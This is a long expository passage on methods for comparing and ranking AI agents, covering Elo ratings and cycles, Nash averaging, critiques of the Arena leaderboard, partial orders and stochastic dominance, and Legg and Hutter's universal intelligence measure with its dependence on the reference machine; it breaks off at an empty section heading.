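Arpad Elo's chess ratings use the same formula on another scale, with 10^(r/400) in place of e^θ. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 200 means a 76% chance of winning. After each game, a player's rating changes by a constant, often 32, times the difference between the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the predicted chance of winning. A favorite with a 76% chance gains about 8 points for a win and loses about 24 for a loss.

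The rating formula adjusts players' ratings until each player's predicted number of wins matches the actual number. If rock, paper and scissors play one another equally often, each wins half its games, so all three get the same rating. The formula then gives even odds for every contest, although paper always beats rock. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues point out in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) that many different tables of results lead to identical ratings in this way.

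The results of pairwise contests can be separated into a part that ratings capture and a part they miss. One agent's advantage over another is the logarithm of its odds of winning, expressed here in Elo points. Suppose A has an advantage of 60 points over B, B has 60 over C, and C has 30 over A. Each agent's rating is its average advantage over all three agents, counting zero against itself. This gives 10 for A, 0 for B and −10 for C. The differences between these ratings are the transitive part of the results. Subtracting them leaves the cyclic part, an advantage of 50 points for A over B, 50 for B over C and 50 for C over A. A leaderboard based on the ratings would rank the agents A, B, C, and its readers couldn't tell that C beats A more often than not.

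Elo ratings reproduce the odds exactly only when the cyclic part is zero. This is stricter than having no circles, because if A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A must beat C at exactly 6 to 1. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, prove that Elo can fail even in simple games without circles. Suppose A beats both B and C in 51% of games, while B beats C in 99%. If every pair plays equally often, B wins 74% of its games and A wins 51%, so B gets the higher rating even though A is more likely to win when they play each other.

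Balduzzi and colleagues found a cycle among Go programs. One version of DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a second version in 70% of games, the second beat a program called Zen in every game, and Zen beat the first in 60%. Elo ratings, fitted to these three programs and five more versions of AlphaGo, picked the wrong favorite in two of the three pairings. Adding two more numbers per program corrected both predictions. These numbers place each program at a point on a plane, and a program gains an advantage over opponents that lie less than half a turn counterclockwise from it around the center. Three programs spaced evenly around a circle can therefore each beat the next. Unlike the families of functions discussed earlier, the extra numbers can represent cycles, because the formula multiplies one program's numbers by the other's instead of comparing them one by one.

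Ratings also depend on which agents take part. If a second copy of scissors joins rock-paper-scissors, rock has more opponents it can beat, so its rating rises and paper's falls. Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging, which rates each agent against a mixture of agents that no other mixture can beat on average. In rock-paper-scissors the mixture is one third of each, and a second copy of scissors only splits the scissors third in two, so the ratings don't change.

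Nash averaging can also choose weights for tasks, by looking for the mixture of tasks that is hardest for the best mixture of agents. Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to 20 agents, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari video games. By ordinary averages, the best programs of the time seemed to surpass humans, but under Nash averaging the human tied for first. The method gives the same score to every agent that has a share in the mixture, so the tie isn't strong evidence of equality. The result does show that whether machines seemed to have overtaken people at Atari depended on how the games were weighted.

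With Nash averaging, the user no longer chooses the weights, but they depend on which agents took part, and a small change in the results can shift them abruptly. The method still relies on the size of scores. According to *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), it would rank one expected win of 10 above seven wins of 1.

### Where cycles occur in games

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that cycles are common among middling players and rare among the strongest and weakest. A plot with skill as height and the number of cycles at each skill level as width is therefore shaped like a spinning top. Strong players have few exploitable habits, so style affects their results less. Cycles are rare among the weakest players because few strategies are bad enough to lose to everything else. Czarnecki and colleagues found this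 shape in nine real games.

Go provably contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, each beating the next. Players can use their early moves as a code to tell each other which strategy they are following, while either could still win. They can then play on so that the winner matches any chosen table of results, including a circular one. Even tic-tac-toe allows 47 strategies with any pattern of wins and losses among them. No one trying to win would play like this, so the proof doesn't show that tournament players will meet such cycles.

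If the spinning-top picture is right, a single rating should describe the best players of a game better than it describes average ones. This offers some reassurance when comparing very capable agents, but only within one game, where winning means the same thing for everyone. People who vote on chatbots' answers may disagree about what makes one answer better than another.

### One ranking for everyone's votes

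On the website Arena, users enter a prompt, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. Arena fits a Bradley–Terry ranking to the votes. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) analyzes about 89,000 decisive votes on 52 models in 116 languages and argues that one ranking represents these voters badly.

Part of their case is that most votes cancel out, meaning that each is matched by an opposite vote on the same two models. The share is nearly two-thirds in their abstract but 72.28% in the body of the paper, which also gives a definition. One model can still have a clear lead when this many votes cancel. For example, if 100 people vote on a pair and split 64 to 36, 72 of the votes cancel.

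Moondra and colleagues also report that no model in the top 50 has more than a 53% chance of beating another. They calculated this from a 50-point gap between first and fiftieth place on Arena's website, using powers of e. The standard Elo scale uses powers of 10, which makes the chance 57%. In their own ranking of the 52 models, first and fiftieth place are 268 points apart, which gives the top model a 66% chance of winning with powers of e, or 82% with powers of 10. So the odds are close to even for many neighboring models, but not across the whole top 50.

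Grok-4 came third in the overall ranking but last in the one for Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hausa. Rankings for single languages or language families also separated the models much more sharply than the overall ranking did. Some of the extra separation must be overfitting, because a language or family needed only 50 votes to get its own ranking of up to 52 models. Random groups of votes gave narrower gaps between models, which suggests that language matters too, provided the random groups were as small as the language groups.

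Moondra and colleagues propose replacing the single ranking with a small set of rankings. They fitted 389 rankings to different languages, tasks and combinations of the two, then looked for a few that together cover most votes. A ranking covers a vote if it gives the actual winner a high enough probability, apparently at least 65% in the main result. Five rankings covered over 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking.

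That comparison greatly favors the portfolio, since a vote counts as covered if any one of the five rankings predicts it. If five confident predictions for each vote were each chosen by coin toss, at least one would be right 31 times out of 32, or about 97% of the time. Two rankings would cover every vote if one were the exact reverse of the other and both placed the models far enough apart. The overall ranking makes only one prediction per vote, and its odds are often too close to even to count. The 96% therefore doesn't show that voters fall into five groups with different tastes.

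A fairer test would assign each vote to one of the five rankings in advance, using only its language and type of task, and check the predictions on votes not used to fit the rankings. If the portfolio still did much better than the overall ranking, that would be good evidence that a single list hides real differences between groups of users.

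## How can agents be compared without forcing a full ranking?

Moondra and colleagues propose a small set of rankings for chatbots, but each ranking still orders every pair of models. Researchers in education, environmental science, economics and machine learning have developed methods that can leave a pair unranked. The main complaint about these methods is that they sometimes leave so many pairs unranked that nobody can use the result to choose.

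### Listing what a student can do

In 1985 the mathematician Jean-Paul Doignon and the psychologist Jean-Claude Falmagne introduced knowledge space theory, which describes a student by the set of problem types the student has mastered. They call this set the student's knowledge state. Suppose a test covers addition, subtraction, multiplication and long division. Students need addition before they can learn subtraction or multiplication, and all three before long division. Four items have 16 possible subsets, but only six fit these prerequisites:

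- nothing
- addition
- addition and subtraction
- addition and multiplication
- addition, subtraction and multiplication
- all four

A student who can add and subtract and a student who can add and multiply both score 2 out of 4. Neither student's set of skills contains the other's, so the students are incomparable and need different lessons next, which you can't tell from their scores alone.

The method takes a list of items and their prerequisites, which come from teachers or from records of students' answers. In a knowledge space, combining two possible states always gives another possible state, on the assumption that two students could teach each other what they know. The prerequisites also shorten the test, because a student who multiplies correctly must be able to add. In this example, two or three questions always identify a student's state if the student makes no slips or lucky guesses.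 Practical versions allow for both by giving each state a probability and updating it after every answer.

The main problem is the number of states, which doubles with each item that has no prerequisite link to the others. Twenty such items give more than a million states. The prerequisites also may not hold for AI systems, because they describe how people learn. A model that passes a hard item may fail an easier one, so an examiner would have to work out the prerequisites again from the models' own results, and might find few.

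### Hasse diagrams and average ranks

Since the 1980s, environmental scientists have used Hasse diagrams to decide which chemicals to deal with first. One chemical may be more toxic than another but break down faster, so the two are incomparable. Rainer Brüggemann and Ganapati Patil set out the method in a 2011 book on ranking with several indicators. The method starts from a table of objects and indicators and checks every pair for dominance. The resulting diagram shows which objects are not dominated by any other and which pairs are incomparable. The method takes little computation, but a diagram of more than a few dozen objects is hard to read.

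Officials often want a list anyway. The usual method is to take all the linear extensions of the partial order, which are the full rankings consistent with it, and average each object's place in them. Counting from the bottom, agent C from the first table averages 1, and A and B average 2.5 each. This gives every agent a number without weighting the tasks.

Average ranks can mislead, though. Suppose a specialist with results of 30, 95 and 30 joins the three agents. It is incomparable with all of them, so it can take any place in the list, and its average rank is 2.5 out of 4, above C at 1.25 and below A and B at 3.125. An agent that is incomparable with all the others always has an average rank exactly in the middle, however good or bad it is at its speciality, so a reader may think it is mediocre when there is too little information to rank it.

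If the newcomer is a slightly worse version of A, with results of 89, 39 and 59, A's average rises to 3.67 and B's to 3, although neither agent has changed. A company could exploit this in the same way it could exploit a ranking based on average places.

Counting linear extensions is also very slow for large groups, so users either sample them or use a shortcut that Brüggemann and colleagues proposed. If an object dominates s of the n objects and is incomparable with u of them, its average place is roughly

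(s + 1)(n + 1) / (n + 1 − u).

The formula treats each incomparable object as if it were placed at random above or below the object being ranked, independently of the others. For A in the group of three, it gives 2.67 instead of the exact 2.5.

### Using the size of differences

A Hasse diagram records only which result is higher. Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance*, also use the size of the difference. They compare classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories) by several quality measures on several data sets. They treat the data sets as a random sample of the problems a classifier might face.

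Under generalized stochastic dominance, one classifier dominates another if its expected utility is at least as high under every admissible utility function, where a utility function gives a value to each combination of results. Ordinary stochastic dominance admits every function that gives a higher value to a combination that is better on all measures. The generalized version also requires that one improvement add at least as much value as another if it is at least as large on every measure whose differences are meaningful. This excludes some functions, so dominance is easier to establish.

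Suppose one classifier is 60% and 80% accurate on two data sets, and another is 50% and 85% accurate. Someone who only values accuracy above 83% would prefer the second, so ordinary stochastic dominance leaves the pair unranked. Generalized stochastic dominance requires a larger gain in accuracy to be worth at least as much as a smaller one. This excludes that person's utility function, since it gives no value to the step from 50% to 60% but some value to the smaller step from 80% to 85%. The first classifier therefore ranks higher.

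If all measures have meaningful differences and every combination of scores is possible, the only functions left are weighted sums with positive weights. The method then compares the classifiers' averages on each measure. In practice the computer checks only the combinations that occurred, which excludes fewer functions and leaves more pairs unranked. Either way, the method averages over data sets, though it doesn't weight the measures against each other. Averaging makes sense if the data sets are a sample of future work, but much less sense if each tests a separate skill that a buyer cares about.

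The threshold δ is the smallest gain in utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, that any strict improvement must bring. Raising δ excludes more utility functions, so it can add rankings but never remove one. All the gains must fit between 0 and 1, which limits how high δ can be. With eleven results, each better than the one before, there are ten gains, so δ can be at most 0.1.

Jansen and colleagues tried the method on eight classifiers and 16 data sets, using accuracy and two other measures of prediction quality. Ordinary stochastic dominance ranked only two of the 28 pairs of classifiers. The generalized version ranked gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, above all the others even with δ at zero. At the highest possible δ, 0.0077, two pairs remained unranked.

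Another 16 data sets might have given a different order, so Jansen and colleagues tested the rankings for significance. The test pools two classifiers' results, divides them at random into two groups of 16, and repeats this 1,000 times to see how often chance produces a lead as clear as the real one. When δ is zero, the test can't distinguish a narrow lead from a wide one, and no ranking remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Raising δ to 0.00001 allows the test to make that distinction, and they count eleven rankings as significant. Seven of these place another classifier above CART, a single decision tree.

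That count seems too high given the number of tests involved. Testing every pair in both directions takes 56 tests, so the Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% limit by 56. An observed lead would then have to beat more than 99.9% of the random divisions. Only four of the eleven leads do, all of them over CART, while a simpler test based on ranks found three. The method describes more structure in the sample than ordinary dominance does, but 16 data sets are too few to confirm most of it.

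The computation is also heavy, because the number of constraints can grow with the fourth power of the number of distinct results. Eight classifiers tested on 16 data sets produce up to 128 distinct results, and so up to about 268 million constraints.

### The agents that nothing beats

A user may only want to know which options to discard. Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front*, therefore look for the classifiers that no other classifier dominates in the generalized sense. They call this set the GSD-front. Two of the classifiers in their made-up example have these accuracies and speeds:

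| Data set | Classifier 2 | Classifier 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75, slow | 0.99, slow |
| 2 | 0.85, fast | 0.91, fast |
| 3 | 0.91, fast | 0.85, fast |
| 4 | 0.96, slow | 0.75, slow |

Classifiers 2 and 3 are each ahead on two data sets, so neither dominates the other in a comparison by data set. But the generalized method ignores which data set produced which result. Both classifiers have fast results of 0.85 and 0.91 and a slow result of 0.75. The remaining slow result is 0.99 for classifier 3 and 0.96 for classifier 2, so classifier 3 dominates under this method. That conclusion would mislead a buyer whose work resembles data set 4, where classifier 2 is ahead.

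Jansen and colleagues compared seven classifiers on 80 real data sets by accuracy, training time and prediction time. A rule that discards a classifier only if one rival dominates it on every data set kept all seven. The GSD-front kept three, including CART, which had come last when the measures covered only prediction quality. With speed included, CART dominated four of the other six classifiers.

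An undominated agent isn't necessarily better than any other agent. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues, 2025) compared human continuations of 50 prompts with continuations that a language model produced using five methods of choosing the next word. The comparison combined an automatic score with blind ratings by two of the paper's authors. None of the five methods dominated the human text, and this result was statistically significant, though it would lose significance if more than one of the 50 prompts came from a different population. The result also doesn't show that the human text was better than the text produced by any of the five methods.

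### The most typical partial order

Averaging over tasks hides how much the comparison of agents varies from task to task. In 2023 Hannah Blocher and colleagues proposed keeping a separate partial order for each task and measuring how typical each order is, which they call its depth. The idea resembles a median, the middle value in a set of numbers. *Union-Free Generic Depth for Non-Standard Data* (2024) extends the definition to other kinds of data and calls the deepest item the median.

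A partial order lies between a group of observed orders if it contains every ranking they all share and only rankings that at least one of them has. For example, if one task shows only that A beats B, and another shows only that A beats C, then the order with both rankings lies between them, and so does the order with neither. An order's depth measures how close it is to the middle of the observed orders. It is roughly the share of groups that the order lies between, leaving out groups that add nothing beyond what smaller groups provide.

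In *Partial Rankings of Optimizers*, Rodemann and Blocher (2024) applied this to three optimizers, or methods for adjusting a neural network during training. They tested plain stochastic gradient descent and two refinements of it, momentum and Adam, on eight training problems. The criteria were the lowest error reached within a fixed time and the time needed to reach a given error. The most typical order, with a depth of 0.65, ranked all three optimizers and was the only order to occur more than once. The least typical, with a depth of 0.29, came from training an older type of network on *War and Peace*, where the plain method beat both refinements.

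Rodemann and Blocher suggest that a test suite's designer could use this to find unusual problems. The designer would still have to decide whether to remove them. If users still train that older type of network, the unusual problem may be the one that matters most to them.

### When almost everything is incomparable

The deepest order can also be empty, ranking no agent above another. In *Towards Better Open-Ended Text Generation*, Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2024) combined six language models with 59 settings for choosing the next word, and scored the resulting texts for coherence, diversity and predictability. The 354 combinations form 124,962 pairs, counting both directions, and one combination clearly dominated the other in very few of them. They then used 1,314 prompts to compute the depths of orders among four of the combinations that ranked highest in a Bradley–Terry ranking.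 The deepest order, with a depth of 0.977, left all four incomparable.

The choice of candidates partly explains this result, since all four used the same model and method with different settings. Depth also tends to favor the empty order when the observed orders share few rankings, because the empty order then lies between most groups of them. Garces Arias and colleagues could compare only four candidates because the computation can double with each additional observation.

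The main objection to partial orders is that, with many criteria, nearly every pair of systems becomes incomparable, so a developer who must pick one learns little. Garces Arias and colleagues themselves recommend a Bradley–Terry ranking for users who need every pair ranked.

The economist Amartya Sen argues that choosing doesn't require a full ranking. His example is Buridan's ass, which starves between two haystacks because it can't decide which is better. Either haystack is better than starving, so the ass should take one. In general, it's enough to choose an undominated option, meaning one that no other option beats. This works well when few options are undominated, but if all 354 are, it permits any of them.

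Using fewer criteria makes dominance more likely, as the coin-toss odds showed. Merging measures that nearly always rank agents the same way loses little information. But dropping a criterion on which the agents differ gives it a weight of zero, so examiners should decide what to drop before seeing the results.

Another response is to ignore small differences, but one obvious way of doing this fails. Suppose we disregard any gap under five points and rank one agent above another if it leads by at least five points on some measure and the other has no lead that large.

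| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 54 | 54 | 42 |
| Y | 46 | 58 | 46 |
| Z | 50 | 50 | 50 |

X leads Y by eight points on task 1 and trails by four on the others, which is within the tolerance, so X ranks above Y. In the same way, Y ranks above Z, and Z ranks above X. The tolerance therefore produces a cycle among three agents that would otherwise be incomparable.

The threshold δ in generalized stochastic dominance avoids this problem, as Jansen and colleagues prove that the ordering stays transitive at every permitted value. But few users could say what δ should be. In the comparison on 16 data sets, raising δ from zero to 0.004 put ridge regression, a standard statistical method, above two closely related methods, and it is hard to see why a buyer should prefer either value. A tiny δ seems reasonable for making a statistical test more sensitive, but a larger one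 needs its own justification.

### Matching a profile to a task

A buyer can ask which agent is likely to succeed at a particular job without ranking the agents overall. Lexin Zhou and colleagues developed ADeLe (AI evaluation with Demand Levels) for this kind of question and published it in *Nature* in 2026. Its 18 scales include reasoning, attention, knowledge of various sciences, and the time a task would take a person. Experts wrote a rubric for each scale, and annotators use the rubrics to record how much of each ability a test question demands.

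Plotting an AI model's success rate against the level of demand on each scale gives the model's profile. A statistical model then uses the profile and a new question's demands to predict whether the AI model will answer correctly. The ADeLe Team tested this method on 15 AI models from before March 2025. Given one question that an AI model got right and one that it got wrong, both from tasks not used to fit the predictions, the method gave the correctly answered question a higher chance of success 73% to 85% of the time, depending on the AI model, compared with 50% for guessing.

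The scales can also show what a benchmark measures. For 14 benchmarks checked this way, the overlap between the abilities each was supposed to test and those it did test was at most 40%. The overlap was zero for nine of them, including one called "Reasoning".

One agent will rarely dominate another on all 18 scales. In the earlier statistical model where half of the variation is shared, the probability that one of two agents does so is about 11%. But the buyer can choose between models without dominance by comparing their predicted chances of success on one job. Those predictions depend on the quality of the annotations, and a new task may be hard for a reason that none of the scales covers. The figures for this method also come from its developers, and much stronger models have appeared since.

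### Agreement across a range of weights

Someone who doesn't know the exact weights may still know something about them. Sen made this point in 1970 about measuring the welfare of a society. Suppose Nero enjoyed watching Rome burn while other Romans suffered. Almost everyone would say that total welfare fell. They don't need to know exactly how much weight to give Nero's pleasure relative to other people's suffering, because the total falls at every weight they would consider reasonable. If we couldn't compare different people's welfare at all, we couldn't say that the total fell, because we could multiply Nero's pleasure by any number we liked.

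Sen recommends ranking two situations only when every reasonable set of weights puts them in the same order. This leaves some pairs unranked, which he accepts for two reasons. We may not have settled on the weights yet, in which case we can still state the conclusions that don't depend on which ones we choose. Or the idea being measured, such as well-being or inequality, may be ambiguous, in which case a complete ranking would be more precise than the idea. "More capable" seems ambiguous in the same way.

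Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, call the set of weightings that a benchmark allows its weight family. A family with only one weighting produces an ordinary leaderboard. If the family contains every possible weighting, one agent ranks above another only by dominating it.

Most useful families of weightings lie in between. Suppose we agree only that none of the three tasks in the first table should count for more than 40%. Every weighting that meets this condition is a mixture of three extreme ones, so we need to check only those three.

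| Weights for tasks 1, 2 and 3 | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 64 | 69 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 68 | 68 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 58 | 68 |

B ties with A at one extreme of the allowed weightings and leads under all the others, so B ranks above A. Raising the limit to 50% makes them incomparable again, because weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 put A ahead, 75 to 67.5.

This seems the most useful reply to the objection. The limit is an assumption, but a much weaker one than an exact set of weights, and users can understand and argue about it. Someone who thinks task 1 deserves half the weight knows that the ranking doesn't apply to them.

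A less obvious drawback of allowing many weightings is that it gives developers more information about a benchmark's hidden questions. Organizers often reuse these questions for years while developers adjust their models in response to the results, so a model can get better at those questions without getting better at new ones. On a single-score leaderboard that announces only new records, developers learn nothing from most submissions. With many weightings, far more submissions set a record under at least one of them, and developers learn something about the hidden questions from each record.

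Allouah and Duchi prove that, in the worst case, the number of test questions needed to keep the best scores accurate grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions if there is one weighting or a small fixed number of criteria. If all weightings are allowed and there are enough criteria, it grows with the square root. For a million submissions, the logarithm is about 14 and the square root is 1,000. The number of questions needed depends on how many submissions in a row can each become the best by a clear margin under some allowed weighting, so allowing a narrower range of weightings can reduce it.

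They also attacked four real benchmarks for language models. The attacker submitted thousands of systems, each of which randomly split the questions between two models, and then used the feedback to combine the systems by majority vote. When the feedback revealed the profile of every submission that no earlier one dominated, the final system came first on the test questions but not on fresh ones in 95% of trials. The figure was 49% when the feedback revealed only new records in the overall score. On HELM Lite, one of the four benchmarks, the figures were 99% and 1%.

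This was a deliberate attack with up to 32,768 submissions per benchmark, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem. Still, the attack gives organizers a practical reason to fix a narrow family of weights in advance and publish only the comparisons that family supports. This would give users more ranked pairs and reveal less to developers about the hidden questions.

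## Is there a universal scale for all agents?

Even when the range of weights is narrow, someone has to choose that range and the tasks. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid both choices by including every task a computer can simulate and deriving the weights from the theory of computation. They started by informally defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

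### Every computable task at once

An environment here is anything an agent can interact with in rounds, such as a game or a puzzle. In each round the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E.

- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. They may involve chance.
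- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some particular computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of μ. Each extra bit of program halves it.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same positive weight, or the weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence is the best. Someone taking an intelligence test might be asked what follows 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6, 8, and then 58. The weights favor agents that assume the simpler rule.

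The weights depend only on the length of an environment's program, and an environment with a long program can still be easy. For example, every agent succeeds in an intricate environment that gives full reward whatever the agent does.

On this measure Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, scores very low because it can only play chess, which has a small weight. A simple program that records which actions have brought the most reward after each observation scores higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent, scores highest. It considers every computable environment consistent with what it has seen, weights each by its simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. The measure does not account for how much computing an agent needs, so an impossibly large table of stored answers could also score highly, a consequence Legg and Hutter accept.

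No computer can run AIXI or calculate K exactly. Legg and Hutter suggested testing agents on a sample of environments instead, and Legg and Veness worked on a practical version in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

### Changing the reference machine

Suppose there were only two environments, a guessing game and a maze. Agent P earns 0.9 in the game and 0.2 in the maze, and agent Q earns 0.5 and 0.9.

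| Reference machine | Program for the game | Program for the maze | P's score | Q's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 bits | 5 bits | 0.119 | 0.091 |
| Second | 5 bits | 3 bits | 0.053 | 0.128 |

The second machine might have a built-in instruction for making mazes, which would shorten the maze's program and give the maze more weight. This can reverse the order of the two agents even though neither has changed. P scores 0.4 higher in the game and 0.7 lower in the maze, so it ranks first only if the game has more than 1.75 times the maze's weight. Because a program one bit shorter gives twice the weight, a one-bit difference in program length can change which agent is ranked as more intelligent.

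Legg and Hutter acknowledge that agents can change order in this way. They point out that any general-purpose computer can run another's programs through a translator, so changing the machine adds no more to K than the translator's length. But a 20-bit translator can reduce an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter expect the choice between simple reference machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents.

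Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of reference machine can matter greatly if the machine is unrestricted. They use a closely related set of weights, in which an environment's weight is the chance that the machine would produce it if fed random bits. For any agent with a fixed first move, there is an environment that gives no reward after that move and full reward forever after any other first move. A reference machine can be built that runs ordinary programs only if they begin with one particular string of seven bits, and otherwise runs this environment. Ordinary programs then share only 1/128 of the weight, so the agent scores less than 0.01 and every agent with a different first move scores more than 0.99.

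This works even if the agent is AIXI, whose definition uses a reference machine of its own. Swapping the two outcomes puts the same agent near the top. Leike and Hutter remark that on some reference machine, doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy.

Nobody would choose such a machine in good faith, so the result doesn't show that reasonable machines disagree this much. But it is hard to say which machines are reasonable. We could require a short translator to and from some standard machine, but then we have to choose the standard. Markus Müller tried to find a natural one by imagining machines that simulate one another at random, with shorter translators more likely, and asking which machines would come up most often in the long run. He found that the process has no stable long-run distribution.

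### Removing the weights

If the weights are the problem, we could remove them and rank one agent above another only when it dominates the other. Hutter proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002) that no agent dominates AIXI. Leike and Hutter later showed that no agent dominates any other, so the 2002 result does not set AIXI apart.

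Once the list of tasks includes every computable environment, any two agents that behave differently are incomparable. Suppose agents P and Q first act differently at some point. Consider an environment that gives both the same observations and rewards until then. After that, it gives full reward forever to an agent that acts as P does, and nothing to one that acts differently. P gets more reward than Q there, so Q doesn't dominate P. A short rule describes this environment, so it is computable. Leike and Hutter call it a "buddy environment", and every agent has one against every rival, so P doesn't dominate Q either.

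People often confuse this with the no-free-lunch theorem, associated with David Wolpert, which says that all learning methods do equally well on average over all possible problems. For example, take all 16 sequences of four bits. Whatever the first three bits are, the fourth is 0 in one sequence and 1 in another, so any rule for predicting the fourth bit from the first three is right for exactly 8 of the 16.

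The no free lunch theorem depends on giving all problems equal weight, as in the version in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011). Some critics have argued that the theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter answer that their weights aren't equal. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) adds that equal weights treat random data as no less likely than data with a pattern, and that this would make all general learning futile, which contradicts experience.

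The no free lunch theorem shows that agents tie under one set of weights, and a small shift of weight towards problems with patterns can break the tie. The dominance result uses no weights, and it shows that agents are incomparable because each is far ahead of the other in some environment. Favoring simple environments is a good answer to no free lunch, but it doesn't settle how the agents rank, because a rigged reference machine also favors short programs.

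### An election with infinitely many voters

Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, raises another objection to the 2^(−K) weights, which is that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but the simpler ones determine nearly the whole score. He proposes replacing the numerical weights with a vote in which each environment is a voter that prefers whichever agent earns more reward in it. Arrow's theorem rules out a satisfactory voting method for a finite number of voters, but the economists Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann showed in 1972 that satisfactory methods exist when there are infinitely many.

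These methods need a rule for deciding which sets of environments are enough to win an election. An ultrafilter is a rule of this kind, with four properties:

- The empty set doesn't win.
- If a set wins, so does any larger set that contains it.
- If two sets win, so does their overlap.
- For every set, either it wins or the set of all the other environments does.

X ranks above Y if the environments where X earns more than Y form a winning set. Every pair of agents is then either ranked or tied. The ranking can have no cycles, because if X earns more than Y on one winning set and Y earns more than Z on another, X earns more than Z everywhere the two sets overlap, and that overlap is also a winning set.

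If there are finitely many environments, a single one always decides the result, because whenever we divide a winning set in two, one of the parts is also a winning set, and we can keep dividing until only one environment is left. The division may never end if there are infinitely many environments. Mathematicians can prove that some ultrafilters, called free ultrafilters, have no single deciding environment.

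Nobody can use a free ultrafilter to compare two real agents, because logicians have proved that it's impossible to exhibit one. Any choice of ultrafilter also settles some comparisons arbitrarily. In Alexander's example, an agent plays chess as White and then as Black against each of an endless series of programs. Either the games as White or the games as Black must form a winning set, and which one does depends on the ultrafilter.

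Suppose the comparison counts only the games played as White. X is always better than Y as White, and Y is always better than X as Black. A third agent plays like X as White and like Y as Black. It dominates X, because it does equally well as White and better as Black, but the comparison ranks the two as equal. So the method isn't even order-preserving. It also ignores the size of each win. Alexander defends this by arguing that the sizes are arbitrary, since any environment has a copy with all its rewards multiplied by 10,000.

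### When real numbers are too coarse

Alexander's second proposal measures what an agent knows instead of what it does. In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019), he imagines agents that list what they know forever, all of it true. An agent's score is an ordinal. The ordinals start with the whole numbers 0, 1, 2, ... and continue past all of them with ω, ω + 1 and so on.

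A program can stand for an ordinal. A program that prints nothing stands for 0, and any other program stands for the smallest ordinal above the ordinals of the programs it prints. A program that prints only the program for 0 therefore stands for 1, and one that runs forever, printing the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on, stands for ω. To reach larger ordinals, an agent has to notice the pattern in its own methods and write a program that goes beyond them. Its score is the smallest ordinal above all those it knows how to write as programs.

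Alexander proves that X scores higher than Y if X knows that everything Y knows is true and also knows programs that generate Y's knowledge. X can then write a program that prints all of Y's ordinal programs, and this program represents a larger ordinal than any of them does.

Alexander suggests that this counts against an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever more intelligent machines, because a designer would presumably know its creation's code and know that the creation's mathematical beliefs were true. It seems doubtful that the designer would know the beliefs were true, since someone can write a learning program without knowing whether everything it will conclude is correct. Alexander also points out that two designers could avoid the result by each keeping part of the code secret from the other.

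The case for ordinals is that real numbers can't always show how large a difference is. For example, a master agent might design an endless series of others, each significantly more intelligent than the last but significantly less intelligent than the master. If a significant difference has to be at least one point, the scores in the series eventually exceed the master's. Scores of 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, with 1 for the master, put all the agents in the right order, but the gaps between them shrink towards zero, so significant differences soon look negligible.

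*The Archimedean trap* (Alexander, 2020) applies the same argument to rewards. A robot surgeon might have an endless list of mistakes it could make, each significantly worse than the one before but all significantly better than killing the patient. No real-valued penalties can keep a fixed minimum gap between all these outcomes.

Replacing an infinite reward with a very large number doesn't always help. Suppose a red button always pays 1, and a blue button pays an infinite reward on its first, second, fourth, eighth press and so on, and nothing in between. If we replace the infinite reward with a million, the blue button pays on press 1,048,576 and not again for another 1,048,576 presses. From then on, the red button pays more on average, so an agent that maximized the substitute reward would wrongly choose red.

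It isn't clear how many real tasks are like this. Alexander calls his examples from music and ethics speculative, though he shows that the strength of mathematical theories has this structure. As with lexicographic orders, the problem disappears when a test has only finitely many possible results, because a finite set can't contain an endless series of improvements. The dependence on a reference machine is harder to avoid, since the choice of machine can reverse the ranking of two agents even when there are only two environments.

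### Generality as a separate quantity

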